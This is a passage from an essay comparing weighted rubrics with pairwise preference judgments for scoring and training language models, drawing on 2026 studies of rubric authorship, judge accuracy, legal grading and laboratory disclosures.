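Their weights were 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls to avoid. Here is how they would apply to the four earlier answers about red wine on a carpet.

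| Item | Weight | A: blot, rinse, baking soda | B: blot and rinse | C: scrub with hot water | D: buy a new carpet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to blot the stain | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Avoids recommending hot water | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Says what to do if a mark remains | 0.7 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Suggests testing a hidden patch first | 0.3 | No | No | No | No |
| Reward | | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.31 |

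A pair record of A and B would show only that A won. The rubric also shows that A won because it addressed a remaining mark, and that both answers left out the hidden patch. Its scale has a true zero, so C can't look like a good answer the way it did in the pair format.

The rubric gives Answer D 0.31 for not mentioning hot water, and it would give a blank page the same score for that. It also can't reward a virtue its author didn't think of. Everything the author left out is, in Star's terms, the rubric's residual category. An annotator comparing two answers can still reward a clever trick with salt, or a reassuring tone, that nobody listed in advance.

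In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) try instead to infer people's reasons from their comparisons. In their example, a student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably wanted small classes rather than a name that comes earlier in the alphabet, but under the standard formula both explanations are equally plausible. Their software shows people what it has inferred from each choice and lets them correct it. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people each, using the corrections improved predictions of choices the software hadn't been given. This is reassuring because, in the experiment described earlier, people gave reasons for choices they had never made.

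### Do rubrics train better models?

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI trained a small Qwen model on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, which scores answers to health questions against lists of criteria that doctors wrote.

| How the judge scored answers in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| A mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| A mark out of ten, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
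| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that doctors wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The rubrics clearly beat a bare mark out of ten. The test favours them, though, since HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics. On a multiple-choice science test the best version's gain was up to 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. The best version also didn't use the weighted sum. The judge read the whole list and gave a single mark out of ten. And none of the models in the table learned from preference pairs, so the experiment can't show whether rubrics are better than pairs. (A 2025 study by Viswanathan and colleagues did find that training on checklists beat reward models trained on preferences, but for following instructions, where it is fairly easy to check whether an answer complied.)

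### Who writes the lists

Language models write most rubrics, according to a 2026 survey by Chen, Han and colleagues, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. A science example from Gunjal and colleagues shows what can go wrong. The question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers", presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers", affect solubility. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote a seven-item rubric from the reference answer, a single sentence saying ethanol. One "important" item requires the answer to explain immulcifiers, so a model that pointed out the mistake might well lose marks.

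For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write rubrics for 1,147 prompts without seeing the answers. With these rubrics, AI judges picked the answer people preferred 27 percentage points more often, on average, than with rubrics they wrote themselves. The models' rubrics tended to miss unstated requirements, such as places to rest on a walking tour for elderly people. The answer pairs were deliberately hard, and in many of them the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gap is probably smaller on everyday requests.

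In other results, machine-written rubrics did at least as well as human-written ones. In the HealthBench table, the doctors' rubrics did no better than those a model wrote from reference answers. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), rubrics that software assembled from several research reports won 70% of their matches against human-written ones, which won 28%. Rubric quality seems to depend on how much good material the writer has, whether the writer is a person or a machine. For agent safety, *RUBAS* (2026) found that a rubric revised by people was generally stricter than those of GPT-5.1 and two other models.

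### How often judges misapply them

Even a good list of requirements needs a judge to apply it correctly. In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 3,486 items. For each item, the judge had to decide whether an answer met one requirement, a task on which guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Easier items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
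| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | not tested | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not tested | 83.0% |
| o3 | not tested | 84.8% |

These figures make judges look worse than they usually are, because Pan and colleagues threw out every item on which four models agreed at once. In a separate check, such unanimous verdicts were right 96.6% of the time. The labels for the hard items came from two AI models, one of which was o3, so o3's first place partly reflects agreement with its own labels. On a sample of 160 items, the benchmark's labels matched people's verdicts 85% of the time. All these judges are older models, and current ones may do better.

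People disagree about rubric items too. *MeditronFO* (2026) measures agreement on HealthBench items, with 1 as perfect agreement. Doctors scored 0.672 against each other, and the AI judge scored 0.698 against the doctors. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), GPT-4.1 reached 0.707 on a sample of the same data. AI judges are sometimes right when human raters are wrong. In an example from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two of three human raters gave the top mark for accuracy to an answer containing a false claim about LED televisions, while all five AI judges marked it down.

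The choice of judge still changes the result. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same model with five different judges and got substantially different scores. They did better by combining judges and leaving out answers on which the judges strongly disagreed. *RAR^2* (2026) reports gains from repeating each verdict and dropping items whose verdicts change. Both methods treat disagreement as noise, much as Nvidia did when it removed pairs on which its annotators were split. That is sensible for an item about whether a dose is correct, but dropping an item about whether an answer is respectful removes the part of the rubric that people would argue about. Moving from pairs to rubrics therefore doesn't by itself bring back the minority views that earlier datasets lost.

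### Lawyers try both methods

The best direct comparison of rubrics and pairwise judgments comes from law. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce work at three levels of quality for each of 30 realistic tasks, such as drafting questions for a first client interview. Practising lawyers scored some of the work against expert-written rubrics and compared other pieces two at a time.

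Pooling about 50 comparisons per task produced an order with an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended one, where 1 is the right order and 0 is no relation. The rubrics' correlation was 0.150. The comparisons also took less than half the time. A lawyer's single comparison agreed with the intended order only 66.9% of the time, and rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time.

"Quality" here means whatever the researchers' prompts produced. If the weaker versions made the same legal points more clumsily, a rubric that counts points would rightly score them about the same, though a client would presumably care about the clumsiness. A review of legal grading, *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), calls comparison the strongest challenge to rubrics when the aim is to rank answers. It also cites a study of US exams in which an AI judge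 that used a rubric to compare answers with each other did as well as ordinary rubric grading, so the two methods can be combined.

Chen and colleagues identify a likely reason for the lawyers' results. Rubrics separate poor answers from acceptable ones well, but good and excellent answers may both meet every item. *Rubricon* (2026) scored the RubricBench pairs with rubrics from six methods and excluded near-ties, where the two scores differed by 0.10 or less. This removed 38% to 54% of the comparisons, depending on the method.

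### Pairs as raw material

Many teams that train with rubrics still depend on comparisons. Liu, Guo and colleagues extract their checklists from preference pairs by asking what made the preferred answer better. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses human preferences to train a model that writes rubrics. When one of its models was rewarded for rubrics that matched people's choices, the rubrics predicted new choices with 64.6% accuracy, compared with 61.0% when the reward was an AI judge's opinion of the rubrics. General rubrics that people wrote for all questions did little better than chance. *Open Rubric System* (2026) introduces new tests for writing and question answering, labeled by people who compared pairs of answers.

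Chen and colleagues also describe several methods that convert in the other direction, using rubrics to select or create preference pairs for DPO. These methods allow pairs and rubrics to coexist, much as the rotary converters studied by David and Bunn allowed direct and alternating current to coexist.

### What laboratories say they still collect

Leading laboratories say they still collect human preferences but give few details about how. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says it uses data work platforms to find workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists "human-preference data" and reinforcement learning data among the material used after the first stage of training. Neither document says how many judgments the company collected, whether people chose between two answers or more,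 or how much the judgments affected the model.

Anthropic has been more specific about its earlier Claude 4 models, saying in a text that MarketNews reposted that the "vast majority" of their alignment training used standard chat-based RLHF data. Some of that data may have used AI labels instead of human choices, because Anthropic had been mixing in AI labels since 2022. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) describes the Claude 5.5 models, released in September and October, without mentioning comparisons. According to the hub, training aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, a written statement of how the model should behave, and the data may include users' feedback. The summaries are short, so the omission is only weak evidence that Anthropic has stopped using comparisons.

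Lambert says almost everyone who trains on preferences still reduces them to a chosen and a rejected answer, even though the pair is "a convention, not a law".

### How strong was the lock-in?

On one reading, lock-in was weak. Within about two years after GRPO appeared, checkable rewards had become central to training models in maths and code. Nobody had to subsidize the change or get the whole field to agree to it. The old preference files didn't stop researchers from switching, and the most popular free library soon supported the new method.

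But the gain from switching was enormous. A program that checks answers is nearly free, can run continuously and is almost always right on a well-written problem. Even in Arthur's model, a big enough subsidy can always move people off an established technology. The switch therefore shows only that lock-in was weaker than the advantage of nearly free, accurate marking. It doesn't show whether a format only slightly better than pairs, such as whole rankings or graded preferences, could have replaced them.

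The other reading, that researchers stopped using paired comparisons only where answers can be checked and still rely on them for open-ended questions, fits the evidence better. Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, and the rubric researchers still use paired comparisons to test whether their rubrics work. This doesn't show that lock-in is the reason. If the lawyers' results hold elsewhere, comparing two answers is a good way to rank open-ended work, and continuing to do so isn't the kind of error Liebowitz and Margolis were looking for.

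That supports the question annotators are asked more than the format used to store their answers. The lawyers' comparisons were informative because dozens of them covered the same task, while most preference datasets keep one judgment per pair and don't record who made it. Rubric researchers had little old software to preserve and could have tested their work in some other way. They may have chosen pairs so often because pairs are the best test available, or because everyone in the field now recognises a preferred and a rejected answer as evidence of what people want.
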